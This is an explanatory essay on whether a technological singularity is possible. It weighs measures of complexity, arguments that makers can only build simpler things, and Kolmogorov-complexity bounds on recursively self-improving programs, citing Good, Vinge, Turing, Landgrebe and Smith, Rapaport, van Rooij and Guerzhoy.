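# Can humans build something more complex or more intelligent than themselves? The dispute over whether a singularity is possible

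## What the question asks, and four meanings of "complex"

The technological singularity is a hypothetical change in which machines more capable than humans design still more capable machines, so that progress accelerates beyond human control. People also use the word loosely for any very fast technical change. The dispute over whether a singularity is possible concerns the first, narrower meaning.

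Opinions fall roughly into three groups. Some people hold that a singularity cannot happen because nothing humans make can be more complex, or more intelligent, than humans. They compare this limit to the speed of light. Others reply that evolution and machine learning refute the limit, and that the argument for it repeats a creationist premise. A third group accepts that machines can surpass us but denies that a runaway increase in intelligence would follow.

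### Three claims inside one idea

The British mathematician Irving John Good gave the idea its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

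Three years earlier, Good (1962) had described how to get there in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would probably cost many times more, and one with that of a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than the baby machine. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

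The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge did the most to spread the word "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that if people can build a machine as intelligent as a human, there is little doubt that they can build a more intelligent one shortly afterwards. He expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, followed by "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control".

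Both writers move quickly through three claims, some of which could be true while others are false. The parity claim is that humans can build a machine as capable as themselves. The surpassing claim is that they can build one that is more capable. The runaway claim is that such machines would set off an accelerating series of better ones.

Good thought that if a machine could match ordinary human intellect, it was "fairly probable" that one costing twice as much could exhibit ultraintelligence. Vinge also considered speed. He called a human-equivalent mind that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity", and doubted that speed alone amounts to much, since a thousand years of a dog's thinking might never add up to one human insight. Even a mind that runs a million times faster has no more parts than the slow version and does not need a longer description, so a limit on complexity does not obviously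 apply to it.

Even if machines can surpass their designers, runaway improvement doesn't follow as surely as Good's "unquestionably" suggests. His argument implies that each machine can build a better one, but it doesn't establish how much better the next will be or how long it will take. Suppose each generation improves on the last by half as much as the one before: 10 percent, then 5, then 2.5. Every machine would be better than its designer, but the total gain would never reach 22 percent, however many generations followed. Which growth model fits the real case is a separate dispute.

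A ceiling on what people can build could be at either of two levels. If people can only make things less capable than themselves, both parity and surpassing are impossible. If they can at best equal themselves, parity is possible but surpassing is not. Either ceiling would prevent a runaway, but a runaway might not happen even without one.

Good and Vinge both considered the possibility of a ceiling. Good used the word "ceiling" for a future in which machines retrieve information, translate and write music at great speed but without inspiration, and he thought this less likely than not. He suggested in a note that a brain with more than a certain number of neurons, real or artificial, might run into insuperable problems of organisation, as firms and countries can when they grow too large, but he thought there were better explanations for the evidence. Vinge imagined hardware progress levelling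 off because people could not automate the complex design work. These are guesses about engineering, and people who believe in a ceiling usually mean something stronger.

### The ceiling in ordinary words

The stronger version appears mostly in conversation. In *Simplicity-Complexity*, a post on The Philosophy Forum, TheMadFool (2019) called it a "quite obvious fact" that people, however creative, "can never produce something more complex than humans themselves". On this view, human inventions are poor imitations of nature.

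Another poster, Banno, replied the next day that even if nobody can name a man-made object more complex than a person, this shows only that people haven't made one, not that they never can. TheMadFool agreed, and pointed out that the opening post had already allowed for the possibility of speaking too soon. Banno's reply is right, but it only rules out a bad inference. There might still be a good reason to think people can never make such an object, but it would have to apply to future makers as well as past ones, and a list of existing inventions can't provide that.

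The meaning of "complex" also shifts during the thread. TheMadFool first defined complexity by how many parts a thing has and how many relations hold between them. When a poster asked whether the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might then outrank a human, the test became whether we understand the thing well enough to make it. That test makes the ceiling nearly true by definition, because anything we understand well enough to build no longer counts as complex. Others suggested cities and societies, and TheMadFool replied that a truly complex society would show something like consciousness. A poster called "god must be atheist" eventually demanded a unit of measurement, without which no one could rank a person against a hydroelectric dam. That was a fair demand, and several answers to it exist.

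### Four measures

The simplest measure of complexity is the number of parts. John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped to design the first electronic computers, called it "the crudest possible standard" in lectures of December 1949, which appear in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. The count depends on what one takes as a part. If the parts are atoms, for example, any mountain is more complex than any person. Von Neumann warned that choosing parts as large as whole organisms defines the problem away, while choosing parts as small as atoms gets one bogged down in the structure of matter.

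Description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs an object x. A million ones in a row have a tiny K, because a one-line program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a million bits, because it has no pattern and the program has to contain the record itself. Most strings are like this. There are so few short programs that fewer than one string in 500 has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself. Changing the programming language shifts K by at most a fixed amount that doesn't depend on the object. No procedure can compute K for every x, but any compressed file gives an upper bound, and in practice people use these bounds.

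Von Neumann preferred a different notion, which he called complication for want of a better name. He meant an object's "potentiality to do things", judged by "how involved its purposive operations are" rather than how involved the object itself is. An object ranks high if it can do very difficult and involved things. He admitted that the idea was vague and nobody yet knew how to measure it. He also held that an automaton's value depends on its environment, since the traits that let a human survive on the surface of the earth don't help at the bottom of the ocean. Complication is therefore relative to a list of tasks and a setting, and two objects can each outperform the other on some of the tasks.

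Computational hardness is a property of problems rather than objects. It describes how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Finding a name in an unsorted list of n names takes at most n comparisons. Finding the shortest round trip through n cities by trying every route means checking (n − 1)!/2 routes, which is 181,440 for ten cities and about 60 quadrillion for twenty. Better methods need far fewer steps, but the number of steps still grows exponentially in the worst case for every known exact method. The program that tries every route fits on a page, so a very hard problem can have a solution with a very short description. For this reason, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI alignment, warns against confusing computational hardness with description length.

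Hardness is a poor reason to think machine intelligence must stop at human level, because a hard problem is hard for every solver. It matters more for how fast machines could improve. In the 2019 thread, a poster called VagabondSpectre argued that each linear increase in intelligence needs exponentially more observation and calculation, so self-improving machines would hit physical limits almost at once. The poster gave no evidence for that rate. If it were right, it would count against the runaway claim, but not against the claims that machines could match or surpass humans.

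### The measures disagree

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and, on common estimates, between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. Nvidia's Blackwell processor, an AI chip announced in 2024, has 208 billion transistors. That is more than twice the number of neurons in a brain, but even the lowest estimate for synapses is nearly 500 times the chip's transistor count. About 5,000 of these chips have as many transistors in total as the highest estimate for synapses, and a large AI data centre holds many more chips than that.

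Von Neumann made a similar comparison between 10 billion neurons and 5,000 vacuum tubes, a ratio of two million to one. Single chips have since come to hold more transistors than the brain has neurons, but hardly anyone took that as the moment when machines surpassed people. It is also unclear whether a neuron counts as one part, since neurologists told von Neumann that a nerve cell does far more than switch on and off.

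Description length gives a different result. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters and takes 2 bits, so the genome takes roughly 0.8 gigabytes. DeepSeek-V3, an open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At about one byte each, they take about 670 gigabytes, more than 800 times as much as the genome. Both figures are upper bounds on K, and both files would compress to some degree, but only an extraordinary difference in compressibility would close the gap.

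An adult brain also holds the results of decades of experience, which are not in the genome. Recording its 100 trillion synapses at only one bit each, an arbitrary choice, would take 12.5 terabytes, nearly 19 times the size of the weight file. Von Neumann thought human memory exceeded 10 billion binary digits, mentioned counts as high as 10^15, and said that nobody could place much faith in such estimates. The weight file, at 5.4 trillion bits, falls between his two numbers. So even someone who has settled on K as the measure still has to choose which description of a human to measure.

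Two extreme cases pull the measures further apart. Take a terabyte of random bits from a noisy electronic circuit. Its K is almost certainly close to a full terabyte, which puts it above both the genome and the weight file, and it does nothing at all. Anyone can make one, because the noise brings in information from outside. (Whether a process can add to K without help of that kind is a separate and harder matter.)

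The Mandelbrot set, which Banno offered in the thread as a man-made thing more complex than a person, is the opposite case. To test a point c, one starts from zero and repeatedly squares the current number and adds c. The point belongs to the set if the results never grow without limit. The picture shows new detail at every magnification, yet a program of a few hundred characters can draw it. Arbital's *Algorithmic complexity*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment, uses the set to distinguish how intricate something looks from how long its description must be. It adds that a small piece of the set can have a higher K than the whole, because the program must also specify where the piece lies. Similarly, the digits of pi pass statistical tests for randomness, as lecture slides from the University of New Mexico point out, yet a short program can print them.

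| | Number of parts | Description length (upper bound) | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion neurons; 100 trillion or more synapses | 0.8 GB (genome); 12.5 TB (synapses at one bit each) | Very high, over a wide range of tasks |
| AI system | 208 billion transistors per chip | 670 GB (weight file) | High on some tasks, nil on others |
| Random terabyte | 8 trillion bits | 1 TB | Nil |
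| Mandelbrot set | Infinitely many points | Under 1 KB | Nil |

Hardness has no column because none of these objects is a problem to solve.

Researchers have proposed other measures to avoid these odd results. The physicists Gell-Mann and Lloyd define "effective complexity" as the length of a highly compressed description of an entity's regularities, leaving out whatever is random or incidental. Random noise then scores close to zero, which fits ordinary usage better. But someone has to decide which features are regularities and which are incidental. Gell-Mann and Lloyd also concede that it would take a great many different quantities to capture everything people mean by complexity.

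The claim "Humans can make something more complex than themselves" is therefore neither true nor false until someone chooses a measure. If the measure is K, the claim is trivially true when the genome represents the human, but false of DeepSeek-V3 when the adult brain's wiring does. If the measure is complication, the question is a real one, and probably the one most people have in mind, but answering it requires a list of tasks.

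Settling whether humans can build something more complex than themselves would not settle whether they can build something more intelligent. Good cited an estimate that a whale's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human's and remarked, presumably as a joke, that perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent. Anyone who measures intelligence by the number of parts would have to take that possibility seriously. Good also saw that fewer parts might not mean less intelligence. Neurons are unreliable, and part of what the brain does may be redundancy that keeps it working when they fail. A machine with reliable components might need far fewer operations for the same thinking. If so, a machine could be simpler than its makers and still more intelligent, and even a real limit on complexity would not prevent humans from building it.

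## The case that people can only make things simpler than themselves

Arguments that people can only make things simpler than themselves come from everyday observation, seventeenth-century metaphysics, the philosophy of mind and, more recently, mathematics and computer science. The arguments are mostly independent of one another, and they set different limits. Some imply that people can make only lesser things, others would allow equals, and the most technical would rule out only one way of building something greater.

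### The record so far

The plainest argument is an induction over everything people have made.

1. People have made things for as long as there have been people.
2. None of those things has matched an organism. Even a bacterium feeds itself, repairs itself and copies itself, and no machine does all three.
3. A pattern that holds over so many attempts probably reflects a limit.
4. So whatever people make in future will probably fall short as well.

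A team at the J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States came closest to an exception in 2010, when it synthesised the whole genome of a bacterium and produced a cell controlled by it. But the team had copied the genome, with small changes, from a natural species, and needed a living cell to put it in.

Banno argued in the 2019 forum thread that people may still make what nobody has made yet. A long run of failures is still some evidence of a limit, but it is weaker evidence because the things people make have become more complex over time. A clock does more complex things than an axe, and a computer does more than a clock. In November 1903 nobody had made a controlled, powered flight in an aeroplane, and anyone who concluded from this that nobody could would have been wrong within weeks.

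Believers in the ceiling therefore need to explain why people can't build organisms in particular. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith offer a reason in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (second edition, 2025). To engineer life, they argue, people would have to model all the working parts on which an organism's survival and reproduction depend. Each part, they say, is itself a complex system in a technical sense that makes it impossible to model, so the engineers would fail at the first step. The computer scientist William Rapaport replied to the first edition in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He says the argument shows at most that nobody can model life fully, and he doubts that engineers need a full model.

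A limit on people's ability to make organisms wouldn't limit their ability to make minds. For example, a machine might be able to design a better machine even if it couldn't heal a scratch on itself.

### A maker must contain what it makes

Another argument concerns makers as such, and doesn't depend on the record at all.

1. To make a thing, a maker must specify it completely.
2. The complete specification must be somewhere in the maker.
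3. Whatever contains a complete specification of a thing is at least as complex as that thing.
4. The maker also contains much else, including whatever carries out the specification.
5. So a maker is always more complex than what it makes.

Without the fourth premise, the argument would allow people to make things as complex as themselves. Von Neumann discussed a version of the argument about machine tools, which seem to need both a description of the part they cut and the equipment to cut it.

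The idea behind the argument is much older. In the Third Meditation (1641), René Descartes considered it evident that the total cause of a thing has at least as much reality as the thing itself, since any surplus would have to come from nothing. He used this principle to argue that God exists. He had an idea of an infinite being, and since he was finite, he reasoned that he could not be its source.

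Descartes did not have machines in mind there, and his scale of reality is too coarse to be much help with them. It ranks an infinite substance above a finite one, and a substance above its properties, such as its shape, but it has no steps for degrees of cleverness. He came closer to the modern argument in *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), where he wrote that if someone has the idea of a very intricate machine, we can fairly ask where the intricacy came from. He suggested that the person might have seen such a machine, studied mechanics closely, or been ingenious enough to invent it.

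Critics had already raised a counterexample in the objections that Marin Mersenne collected and Descartes printed with the *Meditations*. They argued that sun, rain and earth, which are not alive, produce flies and plants. (Most people at the time believed in spontaneous generation.) Descartes replied that animals without reason have no perfection that lifeless bodies lack. If such animals do have one, he added, something besides sun, rain and earth must have helped to produce them.

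The second half of that reply saves the principle, but makes it useless as a limit on what a person can build. If the total cause includes everything that contributes, a human designer is only one part of a machine's total cause, along with earlier machines, other people's discoveries and the results of experiments. The principle would limit what all of these can produce together, but not what one person can bring about with their help.

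Ada Lovelace gave the argument its best-known application to computers in 1843, when she wrote about the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything, and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". If that holds for all machines, then everything a machine achieves was already contained in its instructions, and so in the minds of the people who wrote them.

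Alan Turing replied to Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Some people take her to mean that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asked how anyone can be sure that their own original work did not grow out of what they were taught. Others take her to mean that a machine can never surprise us. Turing said that machines often surprised him, usually because he had not worked out what they would do. He thought the contrary view rested on the false assumption that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns it. Chess is a counterexample, since anyone can learn the rules in an afternoon but nobody knows whether White can force a win.

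A defender of Lovelace can accept all this and reply that the surprise is due to our ignorance, since the outcome was still implicit in the orders. Turing's proposal at the end of the paper is harder to reconcile with her view. He suggested building a machine with something like a child's mind and educating it, rather than writing a program for an adult mind. The teacher "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". If this works, the first premise of the containment argument is false, because the maker has specified only a starting point and a way of learning. People have since built many systems by training them in this way.

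The second premise fails even for things that people do specify completely. No engineer holds the full design of an airliner in their head. Thousands of people wrote it, in files that nobody has read in full. The premise becomes plausible again if the maker is taken to be the whole company and its files, or all of civilisation and its libraries. But this also raises the limit to everything humanity knows collectively, so a machine could outdo every individual person and still be below it.

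The third premise is roughly true if complexity is measured by description length. The exception is a part that takes a long address to find, like a small piece of the Mandelbrot set, but a person who remembers one particular design needs no such address. The premise is wrong if the measure is complication, von Neumann's term for what an object can do. A page of instructions can be enough for a very difficult task, even one its author cannot carry out.

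### A brain cannot understand itself

George Pugh credited his father, the physicist Emerson Pugh, with arguing in the 1930s that if the human brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it.

1. To build a mind equal to one's own, one must understand one's own mind.
2. To understand a system is to hold an adequate model of it in mind.
3. A mind has no room for an adequate model of something as complex as itself.
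4. So no mind can build its equal, and still less its superior.

Bonini's paradox supports the third premise. It is named after Charles Bonini, a Stanford business professor who simulated the workings of firms. John Dutton and William Starbuck wrote in 1971 that a model of a complex system becomes less understandable as it becomes more complete. A map at one-to-one scale would leave nothing out, but nobody could use it. By the same reasoning, anyone who models the brain has to choose between a sketch that omits most of it and a full model that is as hard to understand as the brain itself.

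But an adequate model need not record every detail. The genome that guides a brain's growth is thousands of times smaller than a record of the adult wiring, and smaller than von Neumann's lower figure for the capacity of human memory. Memorising the genome would not amount to understanding it, but its size shows that the instructions for growing a thing can be far smaller than the thing itself. A mind might therefore have room for the principles of its own construction.

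Turing's Wager concerns a different obstacle, that of getting the model in the first place. In the 1950 paper Turing described a small program he had put on the Manchester computer. Given a sixteen-digit number, it replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number, even in a thousand years. At two seconds each, a thousand years allows about 16 billion questions, which would cover fewer than two in a million of the possible numbers. If a small program is so hard to work out from its behaviour, a brain must be far harder. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told an audience that a human brain could be built within ten years, but nobody has built one yet.

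Better data might not help much. *How Hard Is Cognitive Science?* (2021), by Patricia Rich, Ronald de Haan, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij, considers cognitive scientists who have complete and error-free observations of behaviour. According to Against Professional Philosophy's *Intractability in Cognitive Science* (2025), an essay on their work, they showed that inferring the processes behind the behaviour would still not be straightforward.

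Turing, however, used his example for the opposite purpose. He was answering people who said that humans can't be machines because nobody has found the laws that govern human behaviour. His program followed fixed laws, and nobody could find them from outside either. The program was also easier to build than to work out, since Turing wrote it himself, presumably in much less than a thousand years. The wager is therefore evidence against copying the brain from its behaviour, but not against building a mind of some other kind.

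The philosopher Colin McGinn argues for a more permanent limit. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he called a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't give it a grasp of that property. Monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, and people can grasp things that monkeys can't, so it would be odd if nothing were closed to people. McGinn thought the link between brain and consciousness is closed to us. He argued that we know consciousness only through introspection and the brain only through the senses, and that reasoning from what we sense leads only to more concepts of physical things.

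McGinn wrote about consciousness, which may or may not be necessary for intelligence. He also insisted that the link between the brain and consciousness is an ordinary natural property, mysterious only to minds like ours. If he is right, brains have this property even though nobody understands it, and a person could make something with the property by accident, or by a method that doesn't require knowing about it.

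The first premise, that building requires understanding, is false in some clear cases. In 2016 a team at the Venter Institute made a bacterium with a stripped-down genome of 473 genes, without knowing what 149 of them did. The team removed genes and kept those the cells needed to survive or grow well, and the resulting bacterium lived and divided. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin on an older case: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly."

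Understanding still helps people to predict and repair what they build, and perhaps to control it. It could be a mistake to build a mind that nobody understood, but that would not make it impossible.

### Parents and children

Parents regularly have children who are cleverer than they are. In a population whose average test scores stay the same from one generation to the next, roughly half of children score higher than the average of their parents. Parents do this without understanding how a brain works or designing one. The claim that people can only produce minds less intelligent than their own is therefore false if taken literally.

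The usual reply is that parents don't design their children, just as a person who plants an acorn doesn't design the oak. They run a process that evolution developed over billions of years. They pass on their genes in new combinations, and their children stay within the human range. An engineer who starts from silicon doesn't inherit such a process.

The reply does show that children are weak evidence that people could build a mind far beyond their own. But it changes the claim it defends, because the ceiling now applies only to makers who design everything themselves. By that standard, very little counts as made. Brewers, for example, used fermentation for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was. A machine that modified its own source code to produce a better machine would also be using a process it had not designed from the start. Someone could insist that this was not really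 making, but the better machine would still exist.

Anyone who claims that people can only make things simpler than themselves must decide whether running a process counts as making what it produces. If it does, parents are a counterexample. If it doesn't, the claim does not cover a machine that emerges from training, because engineers set up the process but do not choose what it produces. Engineers did design the training process, while parents did not design reproduction, but this difference makes training more like making than parenthood is, so it is not a reason to exclude training.

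### Complex systems resist modelling

Landgrebe and Smith don't rely on the smallness of human minds. They hold that the mathematics required to model a brain is impossible for anyone. Rapaport reconstructs their argument in steps, which come to this:

1. AI is the application of mathematics to modelling the functions of the human brain.
2. The brain is a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which requires a model that predicts what the brain will do.
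4. It is mathematically impossible to model complex systems in that way.
5. So no machine can have human-level intelligence, let alone more, and a singularity is impossible.

"Complex" has a technical meaning here. Complex systems are non-ergodic, meaning that averaging over space and time loses information about them. For example, the average of a million conversations is little help in predicting where the present one is going. Complex systems are also non-Markovian, meaning that their behaviour depends on more than the last step or two, as when a remark from an hour ago changes the meaning of a reply. Landgrebe and Smith add that even approximate models of such systems must fail, because the models' results deviate exponentially from reality.

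Landgrebe and Smith compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine and say it is impossible in the mathematician's sense. Their example is the halting problem. No program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, and mathematicians prove this by supposing that such a program exists and deriving a contradiction. Rapaport objects that Landgrebe and Smith offer no proof of that kind. He argues that they show only that no *known* mathematics can model a complex system, and then conclude that no mathematics ever could. They do consider a new kind of mathematics, but say it would have to be a greater advance than the calculus of Newton and Leibniz, and that leading figures such as Feynman and Heisenberg have ruled it out. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority. Newton's hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined the calculus, so our inability to imagine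 a new mathematics does not show that it is impossible.

His argument about the third premise is even stronger. He distinguishes emulation, which reproduces a system's inner workings in detail, from simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Most AI researchers are aiming for simulation. There is also no generic brain to emulate. Human intelligence covers a range, and a machine would only have to fall within it.

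Landgrebe and Smith reply in effect that the world is a complex system too, so a machine that acts in it needs better models than anyone can build. They say a self-driving car needs the sort of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Rapaport answers that human drivers don't have it. People get by with partial models of the world, and he thinks any mind has to, because a mind with a complete model would be too overwhelmed to act. He also notes that people build steam engines and computers, which Landgrebe and Smith themselves give as examples of systems that resist full analysis.

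Predicting a system and building one like it are different tasks. Nobody can predict what a friend will say over a long dinner, not even the friend. If a mind had to be predictable to be reproducible, no two people could count as having the same kind of mind. A simulated storm soon diverges from the real storm it models, but it still behaves like a storm. Exponential error is a serious problem for duplicating a particular brain and following its thoughts, but it matters much less for building a machine that thinks well.

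They wrote that it was impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a neural network whose responses would suit any given conversation as a whole. But by July 2023, Rapaport thought that ChatGPT arguably gave such responses, although he denied that it understood them.

Rapaport shows that Landgrebe and Smith have not proved their case, but he does not show that human-level AI is possible. He doubted that statistical learning would be enough without systems for explicit reasoning and common sense. Without the claim to mathematical necessity, Landgrebe and Smith's book becomes a forecast that certain engineering problems are too hard, and later machines can confirm or refute it.

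### Learning to be human-like is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have the kind of proof that Landgrebe and Smith lack. They accept that the mind may be a computation and that a human-like program may therefore exist, but they argue that nobody can find it by learning from data.

1. To build a human-like AI by machine learning is to find, from samples of human behaviour, a program that behaves like the humans in the sample.
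2. No tractable method can do this.
3. Engineers have only tractable methods, or slow ones that they must cut short.
4. So whatever they produce in the next few decades will almost certainly not be human-like, and any appearance to the contrary is a "decoy".

"Tractable" means that the time a method takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The second premise is their Ingenia Theorem, which they name after an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia. She can sample freely from a distribution D, which pairs situations with the behaviours that humans might display in them. Her data contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, present or future. She has to find a program A, no longer than K bits, such that for a situation s drawn from D

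Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of human-like ones in situation s, and n is the length in bits of a situation's description. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of pure guessing. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than one over some fixed power of n. If there are two possible behaviours and one is human-like, guessing succeeds half the time, and for situations of 1,000 bits a success rate of 50.1 percent could be enough. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success is not negligible.

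The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver is given pairs, each consisting of a string of bits x and a single bit y, and is promised that either a short, fast program predicts y from x without error, or no program of that length does noticeably better than guessing at random. The solver must decide which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard. A fast method for solving it would yield fast methods for a huge family of other problems, including finding the shortest round trip through n cities, and most computer scientists think no such methods exist.

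Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. One could give it the pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance as if they were situations and behaviours, test the resulting program on new pairs, and repeat this many times. The method would eventually produce a program that beats chance if and only if a perfect predictor exists. It would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so no such method can exist.

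The reasoning is valid, but it applies to arbitrary distributions, while the conclusion is about human behaviour. This is the main point of Michael Guerzhoy's reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). In the informal description, D stands for what humans do, but in the proof it stands for any distribution that a fast program can sample from, including ones unrelated to people. The proof shows that no fast method can learn everything learnable in principle, which computer scientists have known since at least the 1980s. A method could fail on some artificial distribution and still succeed on human behaviour.

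Guerzhoy shows that every step of the argument still goes through if human behaviour is replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The argument would then prove that no machine can learn to classify those photographs, but neural networks did learn to, as Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton showed in 2012. The same steps would even prove that no machine can learn to tell bright images from dark ones. He attributes the error in the proof to confusing the worst case with the actual one. For example, the general problem of satisfying a list of logical conditions is NP-hard, but it becomes easy when each condition mentions only two variables. Rapaport had made a similar point against Landgrebe and Smith a year earlier.

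The proof might be repaired by showing that human behaviour is nearly arbitrary. One might argue that people can follow almost any procedure, so their behaviour must include patterns that no method can learn. Guerzhoy doubts this. Working memory is small, and people who carry out long procedures usually write down the steps, which a learner could then use. Nobody could learn to predict messages that a person has encrypted with a secret random key, but an AI doesn't have to do that to be human-like. A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. Image-recognition networks succeed partly because their design suits the structure of natural images. Nobody knows whether a comparable design exists for human behaviour in general.

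Van Rooij and colleagues present their result as a lower bound, since real engineers have worse data than Dr. Ingenia. Guerzhoy replies that they made her task easier in some respects but harder in another, by requiring a method that works for every distribution. He concludes that their result doesn't bound the real task. He doesn't claim to have shown that human-like AI is feasible, and he agrees with them that nobody has proved it inevitable. They spend much of their paper arguing against people who talk as if someone had.

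Even a repaired theorem might not show that people can't build something more intelligent than themselves. Van Rooij and colleagues write of "human-like or human-level" minds as if the two went together, but their formal condition tests only whether a program chooses behaviours that humans might display. A program that found a better solution than any human would have thought of would fail in that situation. A proof that machines can't learn to behave like people would therefore not rule out machines that behave quite differently and are more capable.

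## Whether a process can produce more information than it starts with

The containment argument has a version that makes no assumptions about minds or designs. It uses description length, it has a proof, and it holds for every deterministic process. If x is what a process starts from and f is the procedure it follows, then

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c.

To see why, take the shortest program that prints x and the shortest program that carries out f, and add a few lines of code that feed the output of one into the other. The combined program prints f(x), so the shortest program that prints f(x) can't be longer. The constant c is the length of the connecting code, and it is the same for every x and f. (Mathematicians often write O(1) instead.)

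Let x be everything an engineer knows and f everything the engineer does. If nothing else comes in, the finished machine's complexity can exceed that of the two together by at most c bits. This is about as close as mathematics comes to a limit on the complexity of what someone can build. *Complexity and Intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists an argument from this kind of complexity among the challenges to self-improving minds inspired by the logician Kurt Gödel. William Dembski's "conservation of information", which comes up in debates about intelligent design, is a separate claim about the odds that a search succeeds.

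### What a trillion steps can add

The limit is tightest for a program that runs for a long time without any input. Let p be such a program, and let s be the complete contents of its memory after n steps. Anyone who has p and the number n can reproduce s by running p and stopping at step n. So

K(s) ≤ K(p) + K(n) + c.

Writing the number of steps, n, in binary takes about log₂ n bits, plus a few more to mark where the number ends. For 2^40 steps, or about 1.1 trillion, that is 40 bits plus roughly ten of overhead. A computer that performs a billion steps a second completes them in 18 minutes. Each doubling of the running time adds about one more bit, so even 10^50 steps, far more than all the computers on earth have ever performed, would add fewer than 200 bits. These figures are maximums. The gain at exactly 2^40 steps is smaller, because "two to the fortieth" is a shorter description of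 that number than its binary form.

A process can produce slightly more information than it starts with, but people who state the limit carelessly rule out any gain. *Is there a model for RSI?*, a June 2008 message to the SL4 mailing list by the programmer Matthew Mahoney, collected arguments for and against recursive self-improvement (RSI). One argument against it was that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can't output a machine with a higher Kolmogorov complexity (K) than its own.

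Peter de Blanc answered a week later, in a message that McCabe (2008) quotes in the same thread. His example was a machine that builds a copy of itself with a model number one higher. The copy does the same, and so on. All these machines differ, and only finitely many programs are shorter than any given length, so K must eventually pass every limit. This refutes the claim as Mahoney listed it, but the refutation matters little because the trillionth machine is about 40 bits more complex than the original, and all 40 bits are its model number.

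### Programs that rewrite themselves

Mahoney later drafted a paper with formal definitions, which Yampolskiy (2015) reports in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. A goal is a function that gives every output a score. A program has that goal if its score keeps rising without limit as the program gets more time to run. Roughly, one program improves on another if both have the same goal and it reaches a higher score in the same time. A recursively self-improving program prints the code of an improved program, which prints the code of a further improved one, and so on forever.

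Mahoney proved that the Kolmogorov complexity (K) of the nth program in such a series grows no faster than log n, because the nth program can be reproduced from the original and an instruction to generate successors n − 1 times in a row. After a billion generations, the gain is at most about 30 bits plus overhead.

Yampolskiy infers that such a program could gain very little knowledge in practice. But by Mahoney's definitions, every program in the series is better than the one before. Mahoney's theorem therefore describes an endless series of improvements during which K hardly grows. This shows that K is a bad measure of improvement, and the theorem gives no reason to think that improvement must stop.

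Mahoney's argument also applies to fewer processes than it seems to. In a September 2008 message quoted in *A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008), he explained that self-improvement in his sense uses no "external information not available at the start". He therefore excluded machine learning, human education and evolution, which have produced most of the capable things we know of. He also conceded that his definitions didn't distinguish a program that rewrites itself from any ordinary program that would do better with more time.

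Yampolskiy sketches a separate proof by contradiction. Suppose a program can't solve some problem. If it could rewrite itself into one that can, the rewriting would be part of its solution, so it could solve the problem after all. The proof works only if "can solve" means "can solve eventually, by any route". A student who can't read Japanese today may be able to in five years, but few people would say that the student can read it now. A commenter on *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, another LessWrong post, argues that a machine may in principle be able to simulate every machine it could build, but the one it builds might run much faster than the simulation.

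### Models that learn from their own output

The bounds so far limit the total number of bits, whereas the data-processing inequality limits the number of bits about a particular thing. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the number of bits by which learning Y reduces one's uncertainty about X. If someone produces Z from Y without looking at X again, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). For example, software can sharpen a blurred photograph of a number plate, but it can only guess a digit that the photograph doesn't determine.

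Leonid Levin proved similar results for K that also allow for chance. Tossing coins raises K without limit, but it almost never raises the amount of information about a chosen target. For example, the chance of guessing 20 unknown bits correctly is about one in a million.

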